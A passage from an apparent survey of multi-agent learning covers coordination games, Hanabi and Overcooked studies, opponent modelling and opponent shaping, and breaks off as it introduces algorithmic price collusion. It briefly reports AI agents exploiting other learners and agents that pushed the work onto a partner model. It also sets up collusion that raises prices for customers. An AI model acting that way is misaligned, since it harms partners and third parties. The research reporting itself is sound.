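Equilibrium selection is the problem of reaching one equilibrium when a game has several. The Stag Hunt and the climbing game have a single best equilibrium, which learners may miss. In other games, several equilibria are equally good, and the agents must settle on the same one. If two agents earn 10 for matching actions and nothing otherwise, neither action is better until one agent starts to favor one. In Claus and Boutilier's simulations of this game, learners coordinated quickly, and each of the two solutions emerged in about half the trials.

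Their penalty game combines both difficulties. Two agents earn 10 if both play a or both play c, but they lose 100 if one plays a and the other c. They earn 2 if both play b and nothing for any other combination. Against a random partner, a and c each average −30 while b averages about 0.67, so learners tend to settle on b and earn only 2.

Whether learners coordinate successfully can depend on when they reduce their exploration. Matignon and colleagues tested plain Q-learners in this game with seven schedules for reducing exploration. Depending on the schedule, the learners found one of the best joint actions in 0% to 97% of trials. In the climbing game, even a schedule chosen for good results succeeded only 16% of the time.

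A more direct remedy is to make the learner optimistic. It records the highest reward each action has ever brought and ignores lower ones, assuming a partner's mistakes caused them. To choose between equally good equilibria, it also keeps its current action until it finds a strictly better one. This method succeeded in every trial of the penalty and climbing games, but its success rate fell to 7% when playing b together in the climbing game gave a random reward with an unchanged average of 7. The learner overrated b because it recorded only the highest rewards. Matignon and colleagues did better with a method that also tracks how often an action brings its highest reward. It succeeded in every trial of that version, and in 58% of trials when all the rewards were random.

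### Sharing credit for rewards

When a team receives a single reward, each agent has to work out how much its own action contributed, which is called the credit assignment problem. Suppose each agent chooses at random between working, which adds 1 to the team's reward, and resting, which adds nothing. An agent with one teammate needs about four rounds before the measured effect of its own work is likely to be twice the typical measurement error. With 100 teammates it needs about 400 rounds, and the measurement is reliable only if the others don't change their habits in the meantime.

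Noisy rewards make this harder still. Matignon and colleagues report that, in a version of the penalty game with random payments, plain Q-learners found a best joint action in 98% of trials with three agents, but in only 6% with four and 10% with five. They describe one approach that gives each agent a separate reward, designed to rise whenever the team's reward rises but to depend mainly on that agent's actions. For example, a designer could compare the team's result with an estimate of what it would have been if the agent had rested. Centralised training, in which the learning algorithm can see everyone's actions, can help make such estimates.

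### The Price of Paranoia

Hunters who have learned to hunt stag may later stop. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) argues that learning undermines cooperation because an agent can't tell a partner's random experiment from a lasting change of policy. Its model is a repeated Stag Hunt in which hunting hare earns the same reward whatever the partner does. In one example, hunting stag earns 5 with a partner and −5 alone, while hunting hare earns 2. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, the expected reward for hunting stag is 10q − 5, which is higher than the reward for hare when q is above 0.7.

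They claim that an ordinary learner just above this threshold drifts towards it exponentially, at a rate that increases with its own learning rate and the partner's rate of exploration, and that the learner never recovers once it falls below. But under their formula for the drift, the learner approaches the threshold without crossing it, so the collapse needs some further disturbance.

Their argument about caution is stronger. Penalising actions with variable returns is meant to protect an agent from an unreliable partner, but in the Stag Hunt it discourages cooperation, because the cooperative action is the variable one. If q is 0.75, stag earns 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. An agent that subtracts a fifth of the standard deviation values stag at 1.6 and chooses hare, although stag earns more on average. A cautious agent therefore needs more trust in its partner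 before it will cooperate. The "price of paranoia" measures the potential loss as the ratio of the total payoff from cooperating to the total from playing safe. Without noise, the ratio in this example is 10 to 4, or 2.5.

Ganguly and colleagues propose that an agent should keep valuing stag at its average return but learn less from each stag hunt while its partner is unpredictable. They multiply the update by

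1 / (1 + βq̂(1 − q̂))

where q̂ is the agent's estimate of q and β sets the strength of the effect. With β at 1, the factor is 0.83 when q̂ is 0.7 and 0.95 when q̂ is 0.95. They predict that this lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.58, but their own approximate formula gives about 0.68 for these payoffs.

The experiments only partly support the theory. In the main ones, the partner did not learn, and its policy varied at random regardless of what the agent did. An ordinary learner ended up hunting stag about 63% of the time, while the modified one cooperated steadily. In a separate test with 40% partner noise, ordinary learners still hunted stag more than 90% of the time, while cautious agents fell to about 50%. The experiments therefore showed the harm from caution but not the predicted collapse of ordinary learners. The theory also assumes that there are two players with two actions each,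 and that the agent sees its partner's action after every round.

### Conventions and Other-Play

Agents that have found an excellent equilibrium together can still fail with new partners. Suppose two players must each pull one of ten levers, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1 every time. But another pair will probably settle on a different lever, so if members of separate pairs play together, they match about one time in nine and average 0.11. Two strangers who think this through should both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can single out without agreeing in advance.

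Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, turned this reasoning into a training method. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without any practice together. Other-Play starts from a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important, such as swapping two 1-point levers. During training, the agent plays with a copy of itself whose labels have been shuffled. If π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and φ is a random relabelling, the method looks for policies that maximise the average of

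U(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all the relabellings. An agent that favours one 1-point lever then matches its shuffled partner only one time in nine, whereas shuffling never moves the 0.9 lever. Hu and colleagues proved that if one player uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than use it too, provided that the players share no labels for breaking the symmetries.

They tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and try to play the cards of each colour in order. The symmetries are the ways of swapping the colours. The maximum score is 25, and the table shows the average scores of two-player teams.

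| Training method | With its training partner | With an agent from a separate training run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The teams played almost equally well on their own, but their conventions were incompatible. One self-play agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". The card-prediction task helped about as much as Other-Play, probably because it encouraged agents to rely on what hints literally revealed. Other-Play still allowed some private codes, because an agent can use a hint of any colour to mean the same arbitrary thing.

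Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two bots. With the Other-Play bot, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With a strong self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 and lost all their lives in 85% of games. On matched decks, the Other-Play bot did better 15 times, worse three times and equally well twice. Even so, 15.75 is well below the 22.07 that such bots averaged with each other. The method also needs someone to supply the symmetries.

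### Cooking with people

Human partners add another difficulty because they make mistakes. A minimax player can safely assume that its opponent will play perfectly. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, show why this assumption fails with a partner. In one of their examples, an agent chooses a branch that yields a reward of 8 if the human responds well, but the human makes a mistake and both receive 1, the worst possible result.

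The researchers built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. Each soup earns the team 20 points. They trained some agents in self-play, some in a small population of agents, and some with a model that imitated recorded human play. Then 60 people each played in five kitchens with one type of agent.

The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than both other types. They did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Carroll and colleagues had excluded games in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance, but the advantage over population training remained.

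In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents expected traffic to flow in one direction and kept bumping into their human partners until the humans gave way. In another kitchen, a self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for its partner, who was filling the bottom one. Agents that trained with a competent human model from the start often learned to let the model do the cooking, because both received the same points. Carroll and colleagues therefore began most of the training in self-play and introduced the human model gradually.

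People also adapted to the agents, which probably made the self-play agents look better than they had in simulation. The human model did not adapt, so agents trained with it never learned to take advantage of a partner who was learning.

### Where the benchmarks stand

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) questioned how much the original kitchens test coordination. They measured how far the scores of self-play agents fell when the agents played with partners from separate training runs. The average score fell from 214 to 96 in the ring kitchen and from 163 to 59 in a kitchen with a long central counter. The researchers then trained new agents in self-play, but started their games from positions that mismatched partners had reached. The loss shrank from 118 to 71 points in the ring kitchen and from 104 to 44 in the counter kitchen, and almost disappeared in a third. Much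 of the apparent failure to coordinate therefore came from agents being unable to handle unfamiliar positions.

Gessler and colleagues designed a new version to make coordination itself harder. Cooks see only part of the kitchen, and sometimes only one of them knows the recipe. In some kitchens, no fixed policy is enough, and partners have to work out a signalling system as they play.

That version was still difficult for every method they tried, but Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues reported much better results in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026). They asked language models to write a computer program as a policy for cooperating with unknown partners, test it in self-play and revise it. The table shows average scores with a partner from a separate run of the same method. Wrong dishes lose points, so scores can be negative.

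| What partners must do | Kitchen | Self-play | Best earlier method | Best language-model programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the recipe | Simple | 36 | 112 | 197 |
| Demonstrate the recipe | Wide | 40 | 62 | 211 |
| Use signals with a clear meaning | Simple | −55 | 46 | 137 |
| Use signals with a clear meaning | Ring | −12 | 6 | 150 |
| Agree on signals during play | Simple | −81 | 6 | 172 |
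| Agree on signals during play | Wide | −30 | 23 | 218 |

The self-play agents scored between 145 and 195 with their own training partners, so most of the best programs matched or beat those scores while playing with strangers. Chirra and colleagues also found that programs from different model families worked together. Memorisation of the kitchens probably does not explain this, since GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six layouts. Part of the reason may be that language models have learned from similar human writing and may default to the same solutions, whereas the lever puzzle assumes that strangers have nothing in common except the rules.

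Recent work on Hanabi has focused on human-like partners. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained bots on a large set of human games to serve as test partners, and released only 3,079 games for others to learn from. Chirra and colleagues gave their models a written description of conventions that human players use. The resulting programs beat earlier zero-shot methods when playing with a community-made bot that follows those conventions, but when paired with each other, the programs did worse than the best earlier agents. A hybrid that used a program to guide self-play training largely closed that gap and scored highest with both the community bot and the human-like bots. These partners are more like people than agents from another training run are, but they don't adapt as the people in Carroll and colleagues' kitchen game did.

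### Joining an existing team

Ad hoc teamwork is the related problem of joining a team without agreeing on a strategy first, as when a robot joins unfamiliar robots to play football. Hu and colleagues distinguish it from zero-shot coordination because the newcomer usually has time to learn about its teammates during the task, and those teammates may not have prepared to work with strangers.

Suppose a newcomer to the ring kitchen has a teammate who prefers to travel either clockwise or anticlockwise, and who moves in the preferred direction 80% of the time. Each clockwise move multiplies the odds that the teammate prefers clockwise by four. If both preferences were equally likely at first, the odds are 64 to 1 after three clockwise moves, and the newcomer can safely travel clockwise too.

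The same calculation adjusts slowly if the teammate's preference changes. After ten clockwise moves, the odds are about a million to one that the teammate prefers clockwise. If the teammate then switches to preferring anticlockwise, the newcomer needs about 17 more moves on average before the odds are even again. The newcomer would adjust sooner if it could notice the change and discard its old evidence.

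### Noticing a change

Detecting such changes is called change-point detection. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, September 2026) proposes a detector that uses only the team's returns. The detector averages the return over the last eight episodes, measures how sharply that average has been changing, and raises an alarm if the ten latest measurements differ enough from earlier ones.

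They tested it on two agents that learned to communicate. A speaker saw the colour of a target and sent a message, and a listener had to move to the correct landmark. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers changed either the landmarks' colours or the rule for which landmark earned the reward. The table shows averages over three training runs for each change.

| Detector | Change | Episodes before the first alarm after the change | False alarms before the change |
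|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Reward | 251 | 11 |
| Full method | Colours | 262 | 8 |
| Averaged returns only | Reward | 104 | 298 |
| Averaged returns only | Colours | 52 | 300 |

A detector using raw returns noticed each change in only one run out of three, and thousands of episodes late. The detector using averaged returns appears fastest, but it raised a false alarm about every 67 episodes before the change, so it would probably have raised one soon afterwards by chance. The full method's false alarms were around 2,000 episodes apart, so its delay of about 250 episodes is more meaningful. However, the method is sensitive to its settings. Averaging over ten episodes instead of eight increased its delay for the colour change from 262 episodes to 1,100.

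Neither experiment changed a teammate's policy directly, so the results don't show how well the method would detect a change in a teammate's behavior. If the speaker adopted a new code, the team's return would probably fall much as it does when the reward rule changes. The listener could not tell from the return alone whether it needed to relearn the speaker's messages or the task.

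## Methods for learning while others change

A listener that notices a fall in the team's return could carry on as before, discard its old experience, switch to a policy prepared in advance, or try to work out what the speaker is now doing and why. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five categories of response: ignore, forget, respond to target opponents, learn opponent models, and theory of mind. They order them by how complex the assumptions are, not by how well the algorithms perform. Other methods change the training process, for example by letting agents see each other's actions while they learn.

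Several examples below use a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from Albrecht and colleagues. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 5.

### Ignoring the other agents

Independent Q-learning treats everyone else as part of the environment. At each step, the agent takes in the state s, its own action a, its reward r and the next state s′, and updates its estimate of the action's value:

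Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

This works if the other agents' policies are fixed, even if they are random. Suppose an opponent defects three times in four. The learner's average penalty is then 2.25 a round if it defects and 4 if it cooperates, so it learns to defect. In Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' example of a failure, the opponent then switches to tit-for-tat. Always defecting now brings a penalty of 3 a round, while always cooperating would bring about 1. But a learner with no memory of the previous round may never discover this. If it cooperates once, it receives a penalty of 5, because the opponent copies its previous defection. If it then goes back to defecting, it receives no penalty in the next round and credits that good result to defection.

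In central learning, one learner chooses every agent's action, so there are no other learners to make the problem non-stationary. If all the agents share the same reward, a single-agent algorithm that is guaranteed to find an optimal policy will find the best joint policy. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has six actions, two agents have 36 joint actions and five have 7,776. If the agents' rewards differ, the designer also has to combine them into one number, and there may be no combination that leads to an equilibrium. The agents may also be unable to send their observations to a central controller and receive instructions in time.

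Albrecht and colleagues compared independent and central learning in a foraging game. Two agents on an 11-by-11 grid had to collect two items, one of which they could only collect together. Over 50 training runs, both methods eventually learned the best joint policy, which takes 13 steps, but the independent learners improved faster. Each independent learner had only six actions to explore in each state, while the central learner had 36.

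The game suited independent learning. Every episode began from the same position, the agents had little reason to compete, and random exploration fell to 5% within the first 80,000 of a million steps, so each agent's partner soon behaved fairly consistently. A harder version had a 15-by-15 grid, random starting positions and about five billion possible states. Independent learners with neural networks still collected nearly all the items after 40 million steps, which took about three hours on an ordinary processor. With three agents and three items, they collected only about half the items.

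The textbook also cites a 2021 benchmark of cooperative tasks, which its authors wrote with Papoudakis, as evidence that independent learning often performs about as well as the most advanced methods. In that benchmark, however, learners tended to settle on safer equilibria with lower rewards. These results make independent learning a sensible method to try first when agents train together towards a shared goal. They are much weaker evidence for using it against rivals, or with partners who change after training ends.

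### Forgetting old experience

A learner can adapt faster by giving old experience less weight, or none. Upper confidence bounds, or UCB, is a rule for choosing repeatedly among several actions with rewards between 0 and 1. In round t, it picks the action with the highest value of

r̄ + √(2 ln t / n)

where r̄ is the action's average reward so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried it. The second term is a bonus for actions the agent knows little about. A sliding-window version uses only the most recent rounds and ignores everything earlier.

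At the narrow bridge, where the value of going fell from 7 to −5, a plain average that included 100 earlier crossings took 141 tries to turn negative. An average over the last 20 crossings turns negative after 12. The bonus also helps a driver who has given up on going. While the driver waits, old attempts drop out of the window, so the bonus for going rises until the driver tries it again.

Choosing the window's length involves the same trade-off as choosing a step size. The method works for sudden changes, as long as they don't depend on what the learner does. It would not help with the driver who learns to yield to bold cars, because the learner would still judge the action of going by its immediate reward.

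Old data cause a particular problem for agents that use neural networks, because these agents often store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Albrecht and colleagues imagine two programs learning chess. The first wins with a weak opening until the second learns to counter it. The buffer still contains the early wins, so the first program keeps learning that the opening is good. A smaller buffer discards those games sooner. A more precise correction is to store with each step how likely the other agents' actions were at the time, then weight the step by how much more or less likely those actions are now.

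Suppose driver A's buffer dates from when B yielded nine times in ten, and B now yields half the time. Crossings where B yielded get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Those where B refused get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The corrected value of going is

0.9 × (0.5/0.9) × 10 + 0.1 × (0.5/0.1) × (−20) = −5

This answer is correct, even though every crossing in the buffer happened before the change. But the correction relies heavily on rare events. In a buffer of 20 crossings, about two refusals would carry half the total weight. The correction also requires B's current probabilities, which are available to a designer who trains both drivers but not to a driver among strangers. Papoudakis and colleagues report that the correction significantly improved independent Q-learning in one task from the strategy video game StarCraft.

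A large network may still learn the new situation slowly after forgetting the old one. Meta-learning tries to address this by searching, during training, for starting parameters from which the network can adapt in a few updates.

### Preparing for a particular opponent

Some algorithms are designed for a specific kind of opponent. Minimax Q-learning, which Littman introduced in 1994, prepares for the most damaging one. The agent keeps a value Q(s, a, o) for each combination of its own action a and the opponent's action o. After each step, it observes both actions, the reward and the next state s′. It treats the values at s′ as a small zero-sum game, like the penalty kick, and finds the random policy with the best worst case. If V(s′) is the value of that game, the update is

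Q(s, a, o) ← Q(s, a, o) + α[r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a, o)]

Littman tested the method on a simple football game played on a 4-by-5 grid. The table shows the percentage of games each learner won after training.

| Opponent | Minimax Q-learning | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Follows hand-written rules | 53.7% | 76.3% |
| Trained to beat this learner | 37.5% | 0% |

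The independent learner exploited weaknesses in the hand-written rules, but its policy was deterministic, so a trained opponent could beat it every time. An exact minimax policy should win about half its games against the trained opponent. The minimax learner won only 37.5%, which suggests that it had not fully converged.

Like the kicker's one-in-three rule, a minimax policy can't become outdated, but it gains little from a weak opponent or a willing partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, planning for the worst reply means always defecting.

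If opponents' strategies come from a known list, an agent can prepare a policy for each. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give the example of an opponent that switches at random among tit-for-tat and two other strategies. The agent estimates from recent moves which strategy it faces and plays the policy prepared for it. This method handles abrupt changes well, but if the opponent adopts a strategy that isn't on the list, the agent has no suitable response.

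Strategies built to exploit one opponent can also be fragile. In poker research described by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, they did very well against that opponent but poorly against others. To address this, the researchers assumed that the opponent follows the expected strategy with probability p and otherwise may do anything. Lowering p reduces the winnings against the expected strategy but makes the response safer if the opponent plays differently.

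### Learning a model of the other agent

An agent without such a list can build a model from what it sees. In joint-action learning with agent modelling, the agent keeps counts like those in fictitious play, but separately for each state, and uses the frequencies as an estimate π̂(o | s) of the other agent's policy. It also keeps a value for each combination of actions, as in minimax Q-learning. It then values its own action a at

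AV(s, a) = Σ Q(s, a, o) π̂(o | s)

where the sum runs over the other agent's actions. The agent usually takes the action with the highest AV, and uses the highest AV in the next state to update Q.

In the small foraging game, agents with these models reached the best joint policy after about 500,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 for independent learners, and their results varied less between runs. The model can follow gradual changes, especially if it counts only recent actions, such as the last ten in each state. It fails when the state leaves out what the other agent is reacting to. For example, a tit-for-tat player facing someone who alternates between cooperating and defecting will cooperate half the time, so its action counts will look the same as those of a player who chooses by coin toss.

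Another algorithm, MDP-CL, is for opponents that keep one strategy for a while and then switch. It explores at random for a set number of rounds, builds a model that includes recent moves, and plays the best response. Meanwhile, it builds a second model from newer rounds, and if the two differ by more than a threshold, it discards both and starts again. The BPR+ algorithm saves its models in case the opponent returns to an earlier strategy. Both algorithms need the opponent to keep one strategy long enough for them to model it.

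An agent can change its opponent's behavior by trying to learn about it. Suppose agent A plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that either always cooperates or is "grim", cooperating until A defects and then defecting forever. A learns nothing by cooperating, because both types respond in the same way. If A defects, it learns the type in the next round, but against a grim opponent it loses 3 points in each of the remaining nine rounds. If A considers both types equally likely, defecting at once loses an average of 13.5 points compared with knowing the type from the start, while cooperating until the last round and then defecting loses only 9. A should defect at once only if it is more than 60% sure that the opponent always cooperates.

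Albrecht and colleagues also consider two players who both reason this way, each 80% sure that the other always cooperates. Both defect in the first round, which neither of their models allows for, so their beliefs cannot explain what they have just seen.

### Reasoning about the other agent's reasoning

Those two players went wrong because neither considered that the other might be modelling it. Theory-of-mind methods account for this possibility. One of the simplest, level-k reasoning, starts with a level-0 policy that involves no strategic thinking. The level-1 policy is the best response to level 0, the level-2 policy is the best response to level 1, and so on. In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy, each level's policy is the best response to a mixture of the lower levels.

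For example, suppose level-0 players of rock-paper-scissors choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Level-1 players therefore choose paper. If A believes a share w of its opponents are at level 1 and the rest are at level 0, paper earns A an average of 0.25(1 − w) and scissors earns 1.25w − 0.25, so scissors is better if w is above one-third.

This approach can anticipate a change before it appears in the data. If A expects level-0 players to start reasoning about their opponents, it can predict their switch to paper and respond with scissors. But if the opponent reasons one level further than A does, it will play rock and beat A every time. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues add that someone has to specify the level-0 policies in advance, and that most of this research concerns games played only once.

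More general versions give each agent beliefs about the others' beliefs, and the computation required grows quickly. With M possible models at each level and ℓ levels, solving one such problem is roughly as hard as solving M^ℓ single-agent problems with hidden states. With ten models and four levels, that would be about 10,000 single-agent problems.

### Critics that see everyone's actions

A designer who controls all the agents during training can let them share information, even if they must act separately later. Actor-critic methods make this easy because they divide each agent into two parts. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions based on the agent's own observations. The critic estimates returns, and training shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. Since the critic doesn't choose actions, it can use all the agents' observations and actions during training, and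 the designer can remove it afterwards.

A well-known example is MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which gives each agent its own centralised critic. This critic is steadier because the immediate reward for each combination of actions stays the same as the other agents learn, which is also why it helps the driver at the bridge to record B's action. Papoudakis and colleagues write that each agent then "perceives the environment as stationary", which is true of a single crossing but not of a longer task. There, the critic also has to estimate later rewards, which depend on what the others will do next, so its target still changes as they learn.

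Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, uses a single critic for the whole team and also addresses the credit assignment problem. It holds the other agents' actions fixed and compares the action that agent i took with the average over all the actions it might have taken:

Q(s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | oᵢ) Q(s, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ))

Here oᵢ is what agent i observes, and the sum runs over its possible actions aᵢ′. Suppose two robots earn a reward of 10 if both push a crate, 4 if only one pushes, and 0 if neither does. One robot pushes half the time. If its partner pushes, the robot's average reward is 7, so its credit for pushing is 10 − 7 = 3. If its partner rests, the average is 2 and the credit is 4 − 2 = 2. Without subtracting the average, the credit for pushing would be 10 or 4, depending on what the partner did.

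Centralised critics have had mixed results. Albrecht and colleagues report that COMA's estimates can be noisy and inconsistent, which makes training unstable. In a speaker-and-listener game, centralised critics did better than independent learning because the critic had access to both the target and the listener's position. However, information from other agents can also add noise to the actor's updates.

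A centralised critic does not ensure that agents find the best equilibrium either. In a version of the foraging game with a penalty for trying to lift a heavy item alone, agents with centralised critics learned to leave the items alone. Another method, Pareto actor-critic, trains each agent as if the others will choose whatever is best for that agent, which makes sense only if all the agents prefer the same outcome. Agents trained this way learned to collect the items. In the climbing game, they also found the best outcome, worth 11, while agents with ordinary centralised critics reached one worth 7.

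Training with a centralised critic does not prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. Suppose that two drivers train together until one always goes and the other always yields. The critic has learned that there would be a penalty of 20 if the second driver refused to yield, but only the actors remain after training, and the first driver's actor has learned to go. If that driver meets someone from another pair who also always goes, they will collide. Keeping the critic wouldn't solve the problem, because the driver still has to choose without seeing the other's action, and the critic's estimates of later rewards are based on the old partner's habits. Self-play had the same weakness in Hanabi, where it left agents unable to play with partners from other training runs.

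### Training against a population

A designer can prepare agents for more varied opponents by training them against a population of policies. Policy space response oracles, or PSRO, is a general way to build one:

1. Start with one or more policies for each agent.
2. Play every combination and record the average returns in a payoff table.
3. Find an equilibrium of that table, which gives the probability of using each policy.
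4. For each agent, train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
5. Add the new policies to the population and repeat.

The opponents' policies and probabilities stay fixed during step 4, so each agent has a stationary problem and can use an ordinary single-agent algorithm. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player starts with only rock and the other with only paper, both have all three actions by the fifth generation and play each with equal probability. In any finite game, PSRO ends at a Nash equilibrium if it computes the equilibria and best responses exactly. In practice it can only approximate them, and the number of policy combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. With ten policies each, two agents have 100 combinations and five have 100,000.

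AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, used a related method called league training. Its main agents played 35% of their training games against themselves, 50% against past members of the league, and 15% against past "exploiters", agents trained specifically to beat them. The main agents met difficult opponents more often, because an opponent's share of the games was proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p is positive. If p is 2, opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time get about 1%, 23% and 76% of the games.

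In 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the official StarCraft II servers and ranked above 99.8% of human players. This tested it against unfamiliar opponents, but league training explains only part of the result. Before any league training, AlphaStar had learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, and this alone put it above 84% of players. Its opponents also couldn't train against a frozen copy of it, whereas the attackers in the research on Go trained against a frozen copy of their target. Training against a population prepares an agent for the strategies in that population and perhaps for similar ones, but opponents may still find others.

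### Shaping how the other agent learns

The driver who always went at the bridge accepted early losses and taught B to yield. Opponent shaping builds this kind of influence into the learning rule. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary gradient learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating θ₂ as fixed. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and others introduced, instead tries to increase

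V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step that the second agent is about to take to increase its own return. That step depends on θ₁, so the first agent can adjust its policy partly to influence what the other learns. An earlier method by Zhang and Lesser used the same expression but treated Δθ₂ as a fixed prediction.

Matching pennies shows the difference. After 100 steps, two ordinary gradient learners with a step size of 0.025 were 1.64 times as far from equilibrium as when they started. The matcher's payoff was 4xy, and the opponent's next step changes y by −0.1x. A matcher using LOLA therefore tries to increase

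4x(y − 0.1x) = 4xy − 0.4x²

The slope of this expression in x is 4y − 0.8x, and the second term pulls x back towards zero. If both players use LOLA, each step multiplies their squared distance from equilibrium by 0.98² + 0.1², or 0.9704. After 100 steps, their distance is 0.22 times what it was at the start. With Zhang and Lesser's method, the pull is half as strong, and the distance after 100 steps is 0.61 times the starting distance.

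Papoudakis and colleagues report that LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and to play much like tit-for-tat, whereas most earlier learners defected. Against an opponent that copies its last move, a learner loses 1 point a round by always cooperating and about 3 by always defecting, so it learns to cooperate. A LOLA agent takes into account the benefit of influencing its opponent's learning in this way, which an ordinary gradient learner ignores.

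LOLA needs to know or estimate the opponent's parameters and learning rule, and it usually looks only one learning step ahead. In some games, it also fails to converge to stable points where both agents could settle. Its 2019 successor, Stable Opponent Shaping, combines LOLA with Zhang and Lesser's method to restore convergence. Papoudakis and colleagues write that Stable Opponent Shaping performed at least as well as LOLA.

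LOLA also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is wrong if both agents use LOLA. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *COLA* by learning update rules that remain consistent when both agents shape each other. But they proved that even consistent rules can fail to preserve the stable points, so the mistaken assumption did not cause that problem.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) does not need the opponent's parameter gradients. It treats each episode as one move in a longer game, so an agent can learn by trial and error how its current policy affects its opponent's later policy. Agents trained this way reached good joint outcomes with each other but exploited ordinary learners. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted the approach to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Their agents steered other learning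 agents into exploitable positions in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, and towards better joint outcomes in the Stag Hunt. Whether shaping benefits the other agent therefore depends on the game and the shaper's objective. Shaping also requires an opponent that is still adapting, so a language model with fixed weights could be shaped only through the text and memories it carries from one interaction to the next.

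### Reading the other agent's policy

An agent could read another agent's policy instead of inferring it from behaviour. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can inspect the other's source code before choosing an action. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, for example, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each loses 1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched loses at least 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, whereas without access to the code the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

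That program is fragile, since an extra space in one copy would make both players defect. A more flexible program, called FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both can find the proof. However, no general procedure can determine how every possible program will behave, so program equilibrium has remained largely theoretical.

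Lin and colleagues suggest using a language model as an approximate reader, with agents' policies written as ordinary programs instead of neural networks. They hold one agent's code fixed and prompt the model to write a program that responds to it. They then run the program and give the model the game payoffs and any coding errors, which it uses to revise the program. The process repeats as the agents respond to each other's latest code. Lin and colleagues report that this worked in several coordination games and a foraging game. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) with first showing that language models could play this role, mainly through prompting rather than repeated optimisation.

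These tests don't show whether the method can handle conflict. In a simple coordination game, an agent only has to match the action in its partner's code, and then neither has a reason to change. In rock-paper-scissors, two agents that took turns responding to each other's latest choice could cycle through the choices forever. An agent also needs some assurance that the code it reads is the code the other agent will run. The language-model programs that Chirra and colleagues tested in the kitchen game didn't need this assurance, because they worked with unfamiliar partners without seeing those partners' code.

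## Competition between pricing agents

Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can't usually read each other's pricing software, but each can see the other's prices. If one station cuts its price, it gains customers until the other responds. How much a station earns at a given price therefore depends on its rival's pricing policy. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that this makes a seller's problem non-stationary while its rival is still learning.

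Agents that cooperated in the Stag Hunt or the kitchen game made every player better off. But if the stations cooperate in the pricing game, their customers, who are not players, pay more.

### A price-setting game

In Bertrand competition, sellers choose prices and customers then decide what to buy. In the simplest version, the products are identical, so everyone buys from the cheapest seller. If each unit costs 1 to supply and a rival charges 1.50, a seller who charges 1.49 takes the whole market. The rival then has the same reason to charge 1.48, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to 1 and neither seller makes much profit.

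Most products differ a little, so a more expensive seller keeps some customers. Calvano and colleagues model this with a standard demand formula, which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, also use. In Fish and colleagues' version, with two sellers and a unit cost of 1, the first seller's sales are

q₁ = 100w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + 1), where wᵢ = e^(4(2 − pᵢ))

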